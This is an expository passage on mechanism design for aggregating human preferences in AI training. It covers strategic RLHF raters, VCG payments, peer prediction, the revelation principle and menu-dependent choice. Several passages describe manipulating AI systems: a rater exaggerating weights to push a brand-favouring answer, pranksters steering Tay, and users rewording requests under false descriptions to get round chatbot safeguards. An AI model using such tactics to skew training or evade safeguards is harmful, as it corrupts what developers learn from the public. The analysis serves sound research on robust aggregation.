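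Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic rater can ruin the outcome for everyone else under an existing method that estimates each rater's weights separately and then adds them up. Suppose nine raters want useful answers and a tenth wants only mentions of a favourite brand. One answer is useful. The other is useless, barely hints at the brand and is full of bullet points, which nobody cares about. The tenth rater answers as if bullet points mattered nine times as much to them as usefulness does to each of the others. This makes the reported totals almost equal, and with suitable numbers the useless answer narrowly wins, which gives the tenth rater a tiny gain and the other nine none of the usefulness they wanted.

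The attack works because one rater can express a preference as strong as those of the other nine combined. In paired comparisons, that rater does this by choosing with near-perfect consistency, while honest raters choose less consistently. Scaling every rater's weights to the same overall size would weaken the attack, but the developer would lose any information about who really cares more.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method may deliver as little as $1/k$ of the achievable average reward, however many comparisons the developer collects. Their proof gives every answer its own feature, so that raters can rank the answers in any order. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then applies, and it allows only rules in which one rater decides or rules limited to two outcomes. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them,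 and share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. All other answers are worth almost nothing. The shared second choice has a total value of 9.9, but if one rater decides, whether fixed or drawn at random, they would choose their own favourite, with a total of about 1. Rules limited to two outcomes don't help either, because with many possible answers they will usually exclude the shared second choice.

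**The pessimistic median.** Since no method does well in every case, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption and propose an algorithm with four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons alone.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, and do this for every combination of weights within the margins.
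4. Score each possible policy by its worst result over those medians, and choose the policy with the best score.

This assumes that the system can produce every combination of average feature values within some range, so each feature can be set independently. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. A rater who likes directness when the median rater dislikes it can't change the sign of the median by exaggerating, just as the person at 9 couldn't move the dial.

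With exact knowledge of the weights, the rule would be fully strategyproof. Errors in the estimates can accidentally flip a sign, which leaves some room for manipulation. With probability at least $1-\delta$, rater $i$ gains no more by lying than a constant times

$$\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Halving this limit requires four times as many comparisons from each rater. The factor $\kappa_i$ is smaller when the rater's comparisons are informative about every policy that might result. Most RLHF guarantees require good data only about the best policy, but a rater who lies might steer the system toward any of the others.

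If the raters are honest, the loss of average reward is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\,\kappa^{*}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

leaving out logarithms, where $\kappa^{*}$ measures how well the data cover the best policy. The first term comes from using the median in place of the mean and shrinks with more raters. The second comes from estimation error, and doubling the number of raters doubles it unless each of them also supplies four times as many comparisons.

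The first term is too optimistic when opinion is lopsided. If 20% of raters give a feature a weight of 5 and 80% give it −0.5, the mean is 0.6 and the median is −0.5, and adding more raters won't remove the difference. The algorithm would side with the majority, even though they care much less about the feature. Assuming that features are independent is also a strong assumption for language, where a more complete answer tends to be less brief.

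**Voting on one question at a time.** Wojtowicz and colleagues use a different model, in which more rules are strategyproof. Each question has two possible answers, and a person's welfare is a sum over all the questions. The developer records which answer each person prefers, but not how strongly, and settles each question separately. Nobody can gain by voting against their own view if the developer uses a rule in which an extra vote for an answer never counts against it, such as majority voting or following a random rater. These rules still lose welfare, though, and following a random rater can yield even less than $1/k$ of the achievable average.

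Ordinary RLHF is also strategyproof in this model if raters always choose the answer they prefer. If their choices are partly random, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, a rater who would honestly choose an answer 60% of the time does better by choosing it every time. Strategyproofness also fails if the developer optimises harder, as does the earlier result about raters' influence. RLHF then selects the Borda winner, so raters again have a reason to rank a strong rival last.

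### Charging people for their influence

Another approach is to make people pay for the effect their reports have on others. Under the **Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism**, everyone states how much money each option is worth to them, and the option with the highest total, $a^*$, wins. Person $i$ then pays

$$t_i = \max_a \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(a) - \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(a^*)$$

where $v_j(a)$ is the value that person $j$ states for option $a$. This is the difference between what the others could have had without person $i$ and what they get with them.

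Suppose three clinics share a health assistant and must choose between a direct version and a cautious one. The direct version is worth $60 to the first clinic. The cautious version is worth $30 to the second and $20 to the third. The direct version wins by $60 to $50, and the first clinic pays $50, the amount the other two lose. It would pay the same if it had claimed $100, so exaggerating gains it nothing. If the second clinic claims $45 instead of $30, the cautious version wins by $65 to $60. But the second clinic then pays $40, the first clinic's loss of $60 minus the third's gain of $20, for a result worth only $30 to it.

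People often can't put a price on what they want. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) estimates people's values from paired comparisons instead of asking for them directly. In the paper's main example, an electricity grid operator asks households which changes to their heating or laundry schedules they would prefer, estimates what each change costs them, and pays them by the VCG formula. The most a household can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of comparisons it answers.

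*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes similar charges for raters, but acknowledges that most existing RLHF frameworks don't impose them. Charges make sense for clinics buying a shared product, but are much harder to justify for a public consultation, because the measured strength of a person's preference would then depend on how much money they have. VCG also protects only against people who lie separately. If the second and third clinics both claimed $100, the cautious version would win and neither would pay anything, because either claim alone would have been enough.

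### Paying for opinions that nobody can check

A contractor who rates answers all day may not care how the model turns out, and may be tempted to save effort by clicking without reading. A strategyproof aggregation rule does not prevent this. An employer can't solve the problem by paying for correct answers either, because nobody can check whether a rater really found a reply supportive.

**Peer prediction** pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's. Paying for agreement alone would reward raters who always click on the left-hand answer, since they agree perfectly. A better method takes the rate at which two raters' answers match on the same pair and subtracts the rate at which they match on different pairs. Raters who always click left score 1 − 1 = 0. Careful raters who agree on 73% of pairs, about the rate among OpenAI's contractors, score 0.73 − 0.5 = 0.23 if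 the left-right order is random. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) generalises this idea to more than two possible answers. Under its mechanism, no equilibrium pays more than honesty, and honesty pays more than any way of answering without looking.

But raters can also agree by looking at something easy, such as which answer is longer. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied tasks such as grading, where careful evaluation takes effort. They found that occasionally checking a report against a trusted evaluator's gives stronger incentives than many peer-prediction schemes, with fewer checks than those schemes would need. This suits questions that a trusted evaluator can settle, but not matters of taste.

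Peer prediction has a more serious problem when people want different things. Suppose 73% of raters firmly prefer direct answers and 27% guarded ones. An honest rater from the minority agrees with a random colleague 27% of the time and scores −0.23 on average, but would score +0.23 by pretending to belong to the majority. The payments would therefore give the minority a reason to hide views that a developer needs to know to represent everyone.

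The **Bayesian truth serum**, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, is better for people with minority views. People give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. For their own answer, they earn the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share. If 30% of people call a reply harmful when the average prediction was 20%, they each score log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, while those who call it harmless score log(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. People also earn points for accurate predictions. Honesty is an equilibrium because people who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do, so they expect its actual share to exceed the average prediction. The proof requires a large group whose members start from the same beliefs about the population, and it doesn't exclude other equilibria.

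All these schemes also assume that people want the highest average score. A contractor who receives a bonus only above some threshold may prefer a riskier strategy. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, found that without strong assumptions, no existing mechanism naturally keeps honesty optimal for every way pay might rise with the score. Converting the scores into lottery tickets solves this but often makes them less sensitive to the quality of the work. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, proposed a peer-agreement scheme for RLHF that deals with both effort and honesty, but had not yet proved that it has the properties they want.

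None of these payments removes a rater's interest in the result. A campaigner who wants a chatbot to favour one side may willingly give up a few cents per comparison.

### When behaviour counts as a vote

People can still have a reason to misrepresent their preferences when a developer watches what they do instead of asking them. In an *assistance game*, a robot tries to help a person whose reward it doesn't know, and learns about that reward from the person's behaviour. With one person, both sides want the same thing. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that serves several people. Each person demonstrates a task, and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of the rewards it has inferred. Gibbard's theorems apply because the demonstrations work as votes.

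A common method of learning from demonstrations matches the robot's behaviour to the average of what people did. If $N$ people give demonstrations, a person who wants the average to be $g$ should demonstrate $N \times g$ minus the sum of everyone else's demonstrations. On the caution dial, the person at 9 would report 5 × 9 − 18 = 27, or as near to it as the scale allows. Fickinger and colleagues computed such strategies for two simulated people moving around a small grid. The second person did best by acting naturally when the two had similar tastes, but when their tastes conflicted, the second person did better by taking a route they would never have taken for its own sake. In an expanded version later that year, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) proved that a computer can find the best such demonstration quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation does not prevent this kind of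 misreporting.

Acting out a false preference can be unpleasant, which may discourage people from misleading the robot. Someone who orders food they dislike to mislead a recommendation system still has to eat it. Let $\beta$ be the weight a person puts on their reward during the demonstration, relative to their reward from what the robot does later. Fickinger and colleagues prove that no method is open to manipulation once $\beta$ is large enough. Even a moderate $\beta$ helps. In a vote among three people over three options, where the most popular option wins, the share of preferences that leave room for manipulation falls from a third at $\beta = 0$ to a ninth at $\beta = 1$.

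This suggests that a developer can trust a user's choice to copy an answer into their own work more than a click on a thumbs-down button, since the user loses nothing by clicking. But this protection weakens as more people use the system, because a few choices during training may affect a very large number of later answers, and someone who cares about those answers may accept some inconvenience to change them.

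### How often people misreport

There is little direct evidence about misreporting by the people whose judgments train AI systems. One clear case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from users' messages. As Fickinger and colleagues recount, pranksters got it to make racist comments in less than 24 hours by sending it large numbers of extreme messages. Because Tay was an open system and the attack was deliberate, we can infer little from it about how paid raters behave. Rates of agreement between raters don't show whether they misreport strategically either, because honest disagreement and carelessness can also lower agreement.

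Most of the other evidence comes from laboratories and elections. Puppe and Rollmann had 120 people, in groups of five, vote on how to divide a budget, and paid them more the closer the result was to an assigned ideal point. Under the mean, people mostly exaggerated as theory predicts when the best strategy was easy to see, and none of the 288 group results matched what honest votes would have produced. Under the scaled median, 39 of 288 did. More people voted honestly under the median than under the mean, but fewer than the researchers had expected. Many misreported in ways that neither helped nor hurt them. None of the participants who could have gained from a complicated lie, like the one that turns 12.5, 12.5 and 75 into 20, 20 and 60, found it.

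Voters in real elections seem more sincere. *Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (2018) cites an analysis of US primaries in which only about 13% of voters were obviously strategic, slightly more than the share who seemed to vote at random. It also cites laboratory studies in which strategic voting increased as people learned more about one another's preferences. In *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds* (2025), more than 3,700 people ranked parties under voting rules that were new to them, and the researchers judged the large majority sincere.

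People appear to exaggerate when they care about the result, understand the rule and can easily see which lie would help. A contractor paid hourly to compare two answers usually doesn't meet all three conditions, so carelessness is probably a greater risk than exaggeration. The conditions are more likely to hold in a public consultation on a political question, or for an organised group that has worked out how a thumbs-down affects the result.

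## The revelation principle and what it assumes

The revelation principle is the theorem that, under certain assumptions, for any outcome a mechanism produces in equilibrium, even if people bluff, some direct mechanism produces the same outcome from honest reports. In a direct mechanism, the only message is a report of one's type. Researchers looking for the best possible mechanism can therefore limit their search to direct mechanisms that reward honesty, even though this excludes most mechanisms.

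Allan Gibbard proved the first version of the revelation principle in 1973. Between 1977 and 1981, Roger Myerson, Bengt Holmström, Eric Maskin and several others independently extended it to a weaker kind of equilibrium, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences recounts. Myerson later extended it to mechanisms with several stages and to people who take hidden actions as well as have hidden information.

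### Statement and proof

Let $g$ be the mechanism's rule for turning everyone's messages into an outcome. A strategy $s_i$ specifies which message person $i$ would send for each type they might have. The principle has two main versions:

- **Dominant strategies.** Suppose that under some mechanism each person's strategy is best for them whatever the others send. Then a strategyproof direct mechanism exists that gives the same outcome for every combination of types.
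- **Bayesian equilibrium.** Suppose that each person's strategy is best for them on average, given their beliefs about the others' types and given that the others follow their own strategies. Then a direct mechanism exists that gives the same outcomes, and in which honesty is best on average as long as the others are honest.

The Bayesian version covers many more mechanisms, but its guarantee is weaker, because honesty is only sure to be a person's best strategy if the others are honest and the person's beliefs about them are right.

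The same proof works for both. The designer builds a machine that asks for everyone's type, works out the message each person would have sent under the original mechanism, and sends it for them:

$$h(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n) = g\big(s_1(\theta_1), \dots, s_n(\theta_n)\big)$$

Suppose someone of type $\theta$ reports $\theta'$ instead, so the machine sends the message $s(\theta')$. This person could have sent that message under the original mechanism, but $s(\theta)$ was at least as good for them, so they gain nothing by lying. *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025), a set of Brown University lecture notes, says people don't have to lie because "the mechanism lies for them".

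### A first-price auction

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose there are two bidders, and each one's value for the item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A bidder who bids their full value never gains anything, so both should bid less.

If the other person bids half their value, a bid of $b$ (up to ½) wins whenever the other's value is below $2b$, which happens with probability $2b$. A bidder with value $v$ therefore expects to gain $2b(v - b)$. This is largest at $b = v/2$, so when both bid half their value, neither can expect to gain more by bidding differently.

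In the direct version, both people report their values, and the mechanism bids half of each report on that person's behalf. Someone with value $v$ who reports $r$ wins with probability $r$ and pays $r/2$ if they win. Their expected gain is $r(v - r/2)$, which is largest at $r = v$. Someone whose value is 0.8 expects to gain 0.32 by reporting it, and 0.30 by reporting either 0.6 or 1.

Honesty is optimal here only on average. A bidder who knew that the other bidder's value was 0.2 would do best to report just over 0.2. Honesty also depends on the machine shading bids by the right amount. With three bidders, the equilibrium bid is two-thirds of one's value, so if the machine still halved reports, people would overstate their values.

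Brown University's notes give an example with dominant strategies, an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays twice the second-highest bid. Everyone should bid half their value, whatever the others do. A machine that halves the values people report and submits the results as bids turns this into the ordinary second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest reported value and honesty is always optimal.

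### What the theorem does not promise

The direct mechanism reproduces the original mechanism's equilibrium outcome, which may not be the outcome the designer wanted. In the caution dial example, averaging gives 5 after everyone has exaggerated, so the direct mechanism built from it also gives 5, even if the designer wanted the true average of 5.4.

Sometimes no mechanism can produce the ideal outcome. In the piano sale, suppose Erika is the seller and each person's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each names a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In the best-known equilibrium, they trade only if the piano is worth at least 0.25 more to him than to her. If it is worth 0.5 to her and 0.7 to him, she asks for 0.58, he offers 0.55, and she keeps the piano. They miss about 44% of the sales that would benefit both, but these are the least valuable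 ones, accounting for only 16% of the possible gain. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism with voluntary participation can achieve a higher average gain. The revelation principle made the proof manageable, because they only had to rule out direct mechanisms.

Honesty may also not be the only equilibrium. The piano auction has infinitely many others, and in the worst of them nobody gains anything. Similarly, a candidate can lose an election just because every voter believes the candidate can't win. In his work on *implementation theory*, Maskin looks for mechanisms in which every equilibrium is good. Asking people only for their types may not be enough to achieve this.

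### Keeping to the announced rule

The proof assumes that the machine learns everyone's type and then follows the announced rule. If the designer can change the rule after reading the reports, people have a reason to hide their types. For example, a bidder who reports a value of 0.8 expects to pay 0.4 if they win, but a seller who has seen the report could set a minimum price of 0.79. Many indirect mechanisms reveal less to the designer than an honest report to a direct mechanism, which reveals a person's full type.

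Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, found that part of the principle still holds under imperfect commitment when the designer deals with one person. A direct mechanism is still sufficient, and honesty is still an optimal strategy. But the person may not always be honest, because sometimes lying, which leaves the designer uncertain, may serve them equally well. With several people, the principle fails. Evans and Reiche (2008), in *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle*, showed that payments between the parties can restore it if no more than one person has private information. When a developer consults the public, usually at least two people do.

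In *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, Doval and Skreta (2018) proposed a replacement for the revelation principle that treats how much the designer learns as part of the design. The designer chooses both what information to receive and what outcome follows, and any later action must be in the designer's own interest given that information. For AI, this is an argument for deciding what to collect before deciding how to use it. Developers seldom commit to an aggregation rule in advance. OpenAI's staff, for example, decided which proposed changes to adopt after the public consultation.

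### Messages that only some people can send

The proof also assumes that anyone can send any message. Suppose the health assistant's developers want to give detailed dosing information to nurses and nursing students but not to laypeople. All three groups want the information. A layperson can pass as a student, and a student knows enough to pass as a nurse, but a layperson can't pass as a nurse.

If the assistant gives the information to anyone who claims to be a student, laypeople will claim to be students. If it gives the information only to those who claim to be nurses, students will claim to be nurses, and laypeople, who can't make that claim, will go without. The right people then get the information, but only because the students lie. No honest direct mechanism can achieve this. A machine that reported every self-described student as a nurse would do the same for laypeople who said they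 were students, making a claim for them that they could not have made themselves.

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, worked out when the principle still holds under such limits. The condition is that whenever A can pass as B and B can pass as C, A can also pass as C. Wittman (2001) suggested that this condition may be too restrictive for many economic settings.

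A similar problem arises when lying carries a penalty. If the developer of a recommendation system replaces food orders with a questionnaire and simulates what each person would have ordered, the direct mechanism removes the penalty that kept people honest, because they can now mislead the system without having to eat a meal they dislike.

### The cost of asking and computing

For a language model, a person's full type would include how much they value each answer the model might give. Even if answers differed only in thirty yes-or-no features, such as whether they mention a doctor, there would be more than a billion combinations to value. No survey can collect that many valuations. Developers collect a few comparisons instead, so their procedure is not a direct mechanism in the theorem's sense.

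Asking in stages can save much of the effort. If 100 people vote between two answers and the first 51 choose the same one, the other 49 don't need to vote. *Vote Elicitation* studies this idea for elections, where the most useful next question depends on other voters' earlier answers. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*, found cases where asking questions over several rounds reduces the necessary communication and computation from exponential to linear in the size of the problem.

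They also questioned whether a designer should always use an honest mechanism. In some of their examples, running the best honest mechanism requires the designer to solve a problem that is too hard in practice. Under a mechanism that leaves room for lying, one of the participants has to solve the hard problem instead. The designer does as well as under the honest mechanism if the participant solves it, and better if the participant can't. This advantage depends on the participant having limited computing power, so it may shrink when people can ask an AI system to find the best lie.

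The simulation is also demanding, because the machine needs the equilibrium of the original mechanism, and therefore everyone's payoffs and their beliefs about one another. In a first-price auction with two bidders and uniform values, the equilibrium is simple: each bidder bids half their value. But computer scientists believe that no efficient method can find an equilibrium in general.

### People who do not yet know their valuations

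People often have to work out what an option is worth to them. Larson and Sandholm, in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, give the example of two delivery companies bidding for an extra job. To know what the job would cost, each company has to plan its routes with and without the job, and both plans are hard to compute. Companies with limited time have to decide how much planning to do.

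The revelation principle can be made to hold here, but only by defining "type" more broadly. A delivery company's type would have to include its planning software, computing costs and delivery schedule. The company would report all of this, and the mechanism would do the company's planning. This is impractical for a company and even stranger for a person, who would have to report how they think and let the developer think for them.

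Larson and Sandholm therefore looked at mechanisms that collect only valuations, whether finished or partial. They wanted people to have no reason to investigate one another's valuations or to send reports that rule out their own true value. They proved that no such mechanism guarantees both properties in every situation, unless some people's actions never affect the outcome. In a second-price auction, for instance, a company may learn with little effort that its rival values the job very highly, and then not bother to work out its own valuation. The theorem doesn't show how often such failures happen, since one bad case is enough to prove it.

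For a developer surveying the public, the greater danger is that people honestly report a valuation they have hardly thought about. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) shows that asking such people can be worse than asking nobody. Suppose a new product is worth 1 to half of all people and 0 to the rest, so its average value is always 0.5. Everyone sees a free demonstration, which is equally likely to impress everyone or to impress only those who would benefit, and viewers can't tell which kind they have seen. Learning one's own value for certain costs more than 1, so nobody does it.

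People who are unimpressed know that their value is 0, while those who are impressed put theirs at ⅔ on average. The researcher uses a standard method that makes honesty optimal: each person states the most they would pay, and buys at a randomly chosen price if that price is lower. After the demonstration that impresses everybody, the average report is ⅔. After the other demonstration, half the people report 0 and half report ⅔, so the average is ⅓. The researcher's estimate is wrong both times even though everyone was honest, and a guess of 0.5 without a survey would have been right.

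More participants wouldn't help, because the same demonstration misled them all in the same direction. Camara and colleagues add a step in which people first predict the average report and earn a bonus for accuracy. A large enough bonus gives people a reason to learn more about whatever is influencing everyone's answers. They keep learning until their remaining errors are unrelated, so the errors cancel out in a large group. In the best equilibrium the estimate equals the true average, and in every equilibrium it is at least as good as the estimate someone with the participants' initial beliefs would make without a survey.

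The method has limits that matter for AI objectives. Its proof lets the bonuses and the number of participants grow without bound, and the method works for averages but not for many other statistics. Camara and colleagues prove that no mechanism can give even the weaker guarantee for the share of people whose valuation exceeds a given level. A developer would need this kind of statistic to learn how many people would object strongly to an answer, rather than how much people like it on average.

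### Taste mixed with information

A clinic that asks for a more direct health assistant may simply prefer directness, or it may know that patients stop reading when they reach a disclaimer. The developer can't tell which from the request alone, but should count a preference only once, as that clinic's own, and use the information about patients for every clinic, since it would matter to them all.

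*Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024) studies people who hold both kinds of private information. It looks for mechanisms that maximise total expected value and in which nobody regrets being honest after learning the others' types, provided the others were honest. Even under favourable conditions, there is a case where no mechanism that relies only on messages can do both. The revelation principle still holds there, so because honest direct mechanisms fail, all other mechanisms that use only messages fail too.

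Bergemann and colleagues propose settling payments after more evidence arrives. Advertisers bidding for space on a web page know what a click is worth to them and have information about how often people will click. If each pays per click, the payment depends partly on what users do, which an advertiser can't change by misreporting its information. Bergemann and colleagues prove that payments of this kind, based on the VCG formula, make honesty optimal if the shared fact eventually becomes known. An unbiased estimate of the fact is enough if people's payoffs depend on it linearly. Pay-per-click no longer makes honesty optimal when the click rate differs from one advertiser to another. They also apply the method to companies that want to influence a language model's answers, where users' clicks and follow-up questions would supply the later evidence. An earlier proposal, by Claudio Mezzetti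 in 2004, has people report a second time once they know how the outcome affected them.

### Describing oneself to an AI proxy

Machines like the one in the proof, once only a thought experiment, now exist. Advertisers tell automated bidders what a sale is worth to them, and people tell AI agents what they want and let the agents act. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, asked when people do best by describing themselves honestly to such a proxy.

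Let $\pi(t)$ be what the proxy does when someone describes themselves as type $t$, and let $U(a \mid \theta)$ be the average value of action $a$ to a person whose true type is $\theta$. The most this person can gain by misdescribing themselves is

$$\max_{t}\, U(\pi(t) \mid \theta) - U(\pi(\theta) \mid \theta)$$

This compares the best action any description could have produced with the action an honest description produces. The formula does little more than define the gain from lying, but it shows that this gain doesn't depend only on the proxy's overall skill. A useless proxy that does the same thing whatever people tell it gives them no reason to lie. The gain depends on whether the proxy is **loyal**, meaning that for any type it receives, it picks the action that is best for a person of that type among those it can take. With a loyal proxy, a false description can only lead to another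 action from the same set, which is no better for the person than the action honesty would have produced.

Suppose an item is worth $200 to a client in a first-price auction, and the rival bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $300. The client's best bid is $100, and a loyal proxy bids that amount when the client says $200. If the proxy instead bids whatever number it receives, the client should say $100, because winning with a bid of $200 would mean paying the item's full value.

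In July 2026 Dube ran auctions like this one with 25 language models from five providers, telling each to maximise the client's expected gain. Most of them bid half the stated value every time. Dube then applied a cap that cut the part of each bid above $40 by 60%. A client who honestly reported a value of $200 now had a bid of $64 instead of $100, and an expected gain of about $29. Claiming a value of $380 restored the bid to $100 and raised the expected gain to about $33. Honest reporting was no longer the client's best strategy with any of the 25 models, and the best reports overstated the client's value by about 20% to 80% on average.

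A strict limit of $40 made honesty optimal again because no description could get around it, but clients earned about 43% less than they would have with the best bids. Dube proves that honesty isn't optimal whenever a safeguard moves the proxy away from the client's best action and some other description can still produce that action. In a further test, five of the models chose from a list of permitted bids that included the best one. When the client was honest, four chose the best bid and GPT-4o bid too much.

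Dube suggests that the same incentive leads people to reword requests to get round a chatbot's safeguards. A filter that blocks an honest request but allows the same answer under a false description rewards dishonesty. The experiment used an artificial cap on bids, so it can't show how often real safeguards have this effect. Users also have little way of checking whether a proxy is loyal, especially when it belongs to a platform that profits from higher bids.

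### The same preferences under both mechanisms

The proof relies on the easily missed assumption that a person ranks results the same way under the original mechanism and the direct one. Under the original mechanism, a person of type $\theta$ weakly preferred the result of sending $s(\theta)$ to the result of sending $s(\theta')$. The proof needs the assumption to conclude that they also weakly prefer reporting $\theta$ to reporting $\theta'$ under the direct mechanism.

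Of the two mechanisms, one may ask for a bid and the other for a complete account of what the person values, and they may also offer different sets of outcomes. The principle can fail if people's choices between outcomes depend on what else is available, as Barlo and Dalkıran (2022) confirm in *Behavioral Implementation under Incomplete Information*. The wording of the question, or the effort of answering it, might also change how someone ranks the outcomes. The proof would then show that honesty is optimal for the preferences the person had under the original mechanism, but the new mechanism would be asking someone whose preferences have changed.

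## When preferences depend on the mechanism

Suppose a clinic lets each patient choose how the health assistant will answer their questions about headaches. In the guarded setting, x, the assistant recommends seeing a doctor. In the direct setting, y, it gives the likely causes right away. In the hospital setting, d, it always sends the patient to an emergency department. There are two types of patient. When all three settings are offered, type 1 chooses guarded and type 2 chooses direct, and the clinic wants each patient to get that choice.

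The clinic now replaces this procedure with a direct mechanism, built as in the proof of the revelation principle. Patients report their type, and the machine gives them the setting that type would have chosen under the old procedure. No possible report leads to the hospital setting, so patients in effect choose between two settings instead of three.

If type 1 patients still choose guarded once hospital is removed from the menu, honesty is still optimal for them. But if they now choose direct, they can get it by claiming to be type 2, so honesty is no longer optimal for them, even though the larger mechanism worked. The proof fails at the step which assumes that anyone who gains by misreporting could have gained in the larger mechanism by sending the other type's message. Type 1 patients turned down the direct setting there, but only while hospital was available.

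Relabeling the reports doesn't help. A direct mechanism for two types has only two reports, so it can give out both settings only by offering exactly those two. When offered that pair, both types choose the direct setting.

### How an option that nobody chooses can matter

Type 1 may have a sensible reason for switching. Suppose these patients don't know whether their headache is minor or serious, and want to avoid regret. The regret from a setting is how much less it turns out to be worth than the best available setting would have been. The rule of *minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage studied in 1951, is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

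| Setting | Value if minor | Value if serious | Largest regret with all three | Largest regret without hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Direct | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Hospital | 0 | 10 | 8 | – |

With hospital on the menu, a patient who picks direct and has a serious condition misses out on 5 points of value, so guarded is the safer choice. Removing hospital reduces that loss to 2 points and makes direct the safer choice. If type 2 patients instead think a serious cause is unlikely and go by average value, they choose direct from either menu.

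*Menu-dependent preferences and revelation principle* (Saran, 2011) identifies the menu-dependent preferences for which the revelation principle holds and shows that minimax-regret preferences are not always among them. In an example that Barlo and Dalkıran adapt from Saran, two people send messages, and the first person has three to choose from, one of which they never use in equilibrium. While that message is available, all three have the same maximum regret, so the first person is willing to send the one the designer wants. If the designer deletes the unused message, the other remaining message becomes strictly better, and the first person is no longer willing to send the one the designer wants.

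Besides regret, menu dependence can come from the *attraction effect*, in which adding a decoy, an option similar to x but clearly worse, makes people more likely to choose x. *The Economist* once offered an internet subscription for $59, a print subscription for $125, and both together for $125. Hardly anyone would want print alone, but including it makes the combined offer look like a bargain. The decoy need not be available. Barlo and Dalkıran recount that in 1993, supporters of a new nuclear plant in Finland kept comparing it with coal, which was not an option, although their opponents favored solar power.

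### The condition that restores the principle

Type 1 violates the **independence of irrelevant alternatives**. Let $C(S)$ be what a person chooses from the menu $S$. The condition says that for any smaller menu $R$ within $S$,

$$C(S) \in R \;\Rightarrow\; C(R) = C(S)$$

For one person's choices, independence of irrelevant alternatives means that removing options the person didn't choose never changes their choice. Arrow's condition of the same name concerns how a group's ranking depends on its members' rankings. Barlo and Dalkıran prove that the revelation principle holds if everyone's choices satisfy the individual condition. Saran found that a weaker version of that condition is enough.

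*Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) points out that this kind of analysis assumes people care only about which outcomes they can get. The condition therefore doesn't cover people who dislike lying as such, or people whose choices depend on how many messages lead to the same outcome. For example, suppose two of three equally attractive buttons lead to the guarded setting. Someone who presses a button at random gets that setting two-thirds of the time. A direct mechanism that removes the duplicate button reduces this to half the time.

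Developers rely on the same condition when they split raters' rankings into pairs to train a reward model. They assume that a rater who ranked a guarded answer above a direct one in a list of nine would also choose the guarded answer if those were the only two. But a rater like type 1 might order the two differently depending on whether the list included an answer that sent the user to hospital.

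### Designing with decoys

When the condition fails, designers can still achieve a lot, but not with direct mechanisms alone. Barlo and Dalkıran, restating a result of Saran's, show that some mechanism can achieve a goal in equilibrium if and only if, for each person, there is a menu with two properties. The menu contains every outcome that the goal assigns to any of that person's types when everyone else reports honestly, and each type would choose its own outcome from the menu. In the clinic, the menu of guarded, direct and hospital has both properties, but the menu of guarded and direct lacks the second.

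The designer therefore has to find the right unused options as well as the right outcomes. Every type has to face the same menu, because the designer doesn't know which type is choosing, so a decoy that keeps type 1 choosing guarded doesn't work if it also makes type 2 stop choosing direct. *Ex-post Behavioral Implementation* (Barlo and Dalkıran, 2026) reports that the revelation principle also fails for a more demanding kind of equilibrium, in which people wouldn't want to change their messages even after learning everyone else's type.

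de Clippel (2012), in *Behavioral Implementation*, took the theory furthest from the assumption of rational choice. The only information about people in his model is what they would choose from each menu, and these choices don't have to fit any ranking. He proves a "weak revelation principle" for mechanisms in which each person has a best message whatever the others do. The designer can still ask people for their types and base the outcome on honest reports, but may have to add decoy messages that no honest person sends.

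One of de Clippel's examples concerns willpower. Someone who wants to eat well ranks salad above pizza and pizza above a burger as long-term choices, but craves them in the reverse order. They can resist one temptation but not two. Offered salad and pizza, they take the salad. If a burger is also on the menu, choosing salad would mean resisting both other dishes, so they settle for pizza. De Clippel shows that a simple mechanism lets a large enough group of such people always reach the best long-term option, in effect by adding up their willpower.

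The older impossibility results still constrain the designer when people's choices are irregular. Suppose the designer can't rule out any clear ranking of first, second and third choices. De Clippel proves that any efficient rule with at least three possible outcomes gives one person their favourite whenever they have an option they would choose from every menu. This holds whether the rule relies on each person having a message that is best in every case or on a weaker equilibrium.

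### Kindness and messages nobody sends

The menu changes how a patient in the clinic compares settings, and it can also change how people judge one another. In experiments by Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher, people considered an offer of 20% of a cake very unfair if the other person could have offered 50% or 80%. They thought it less unfair if no other offer was possible, and even less unfair if all the alternatives were worse.

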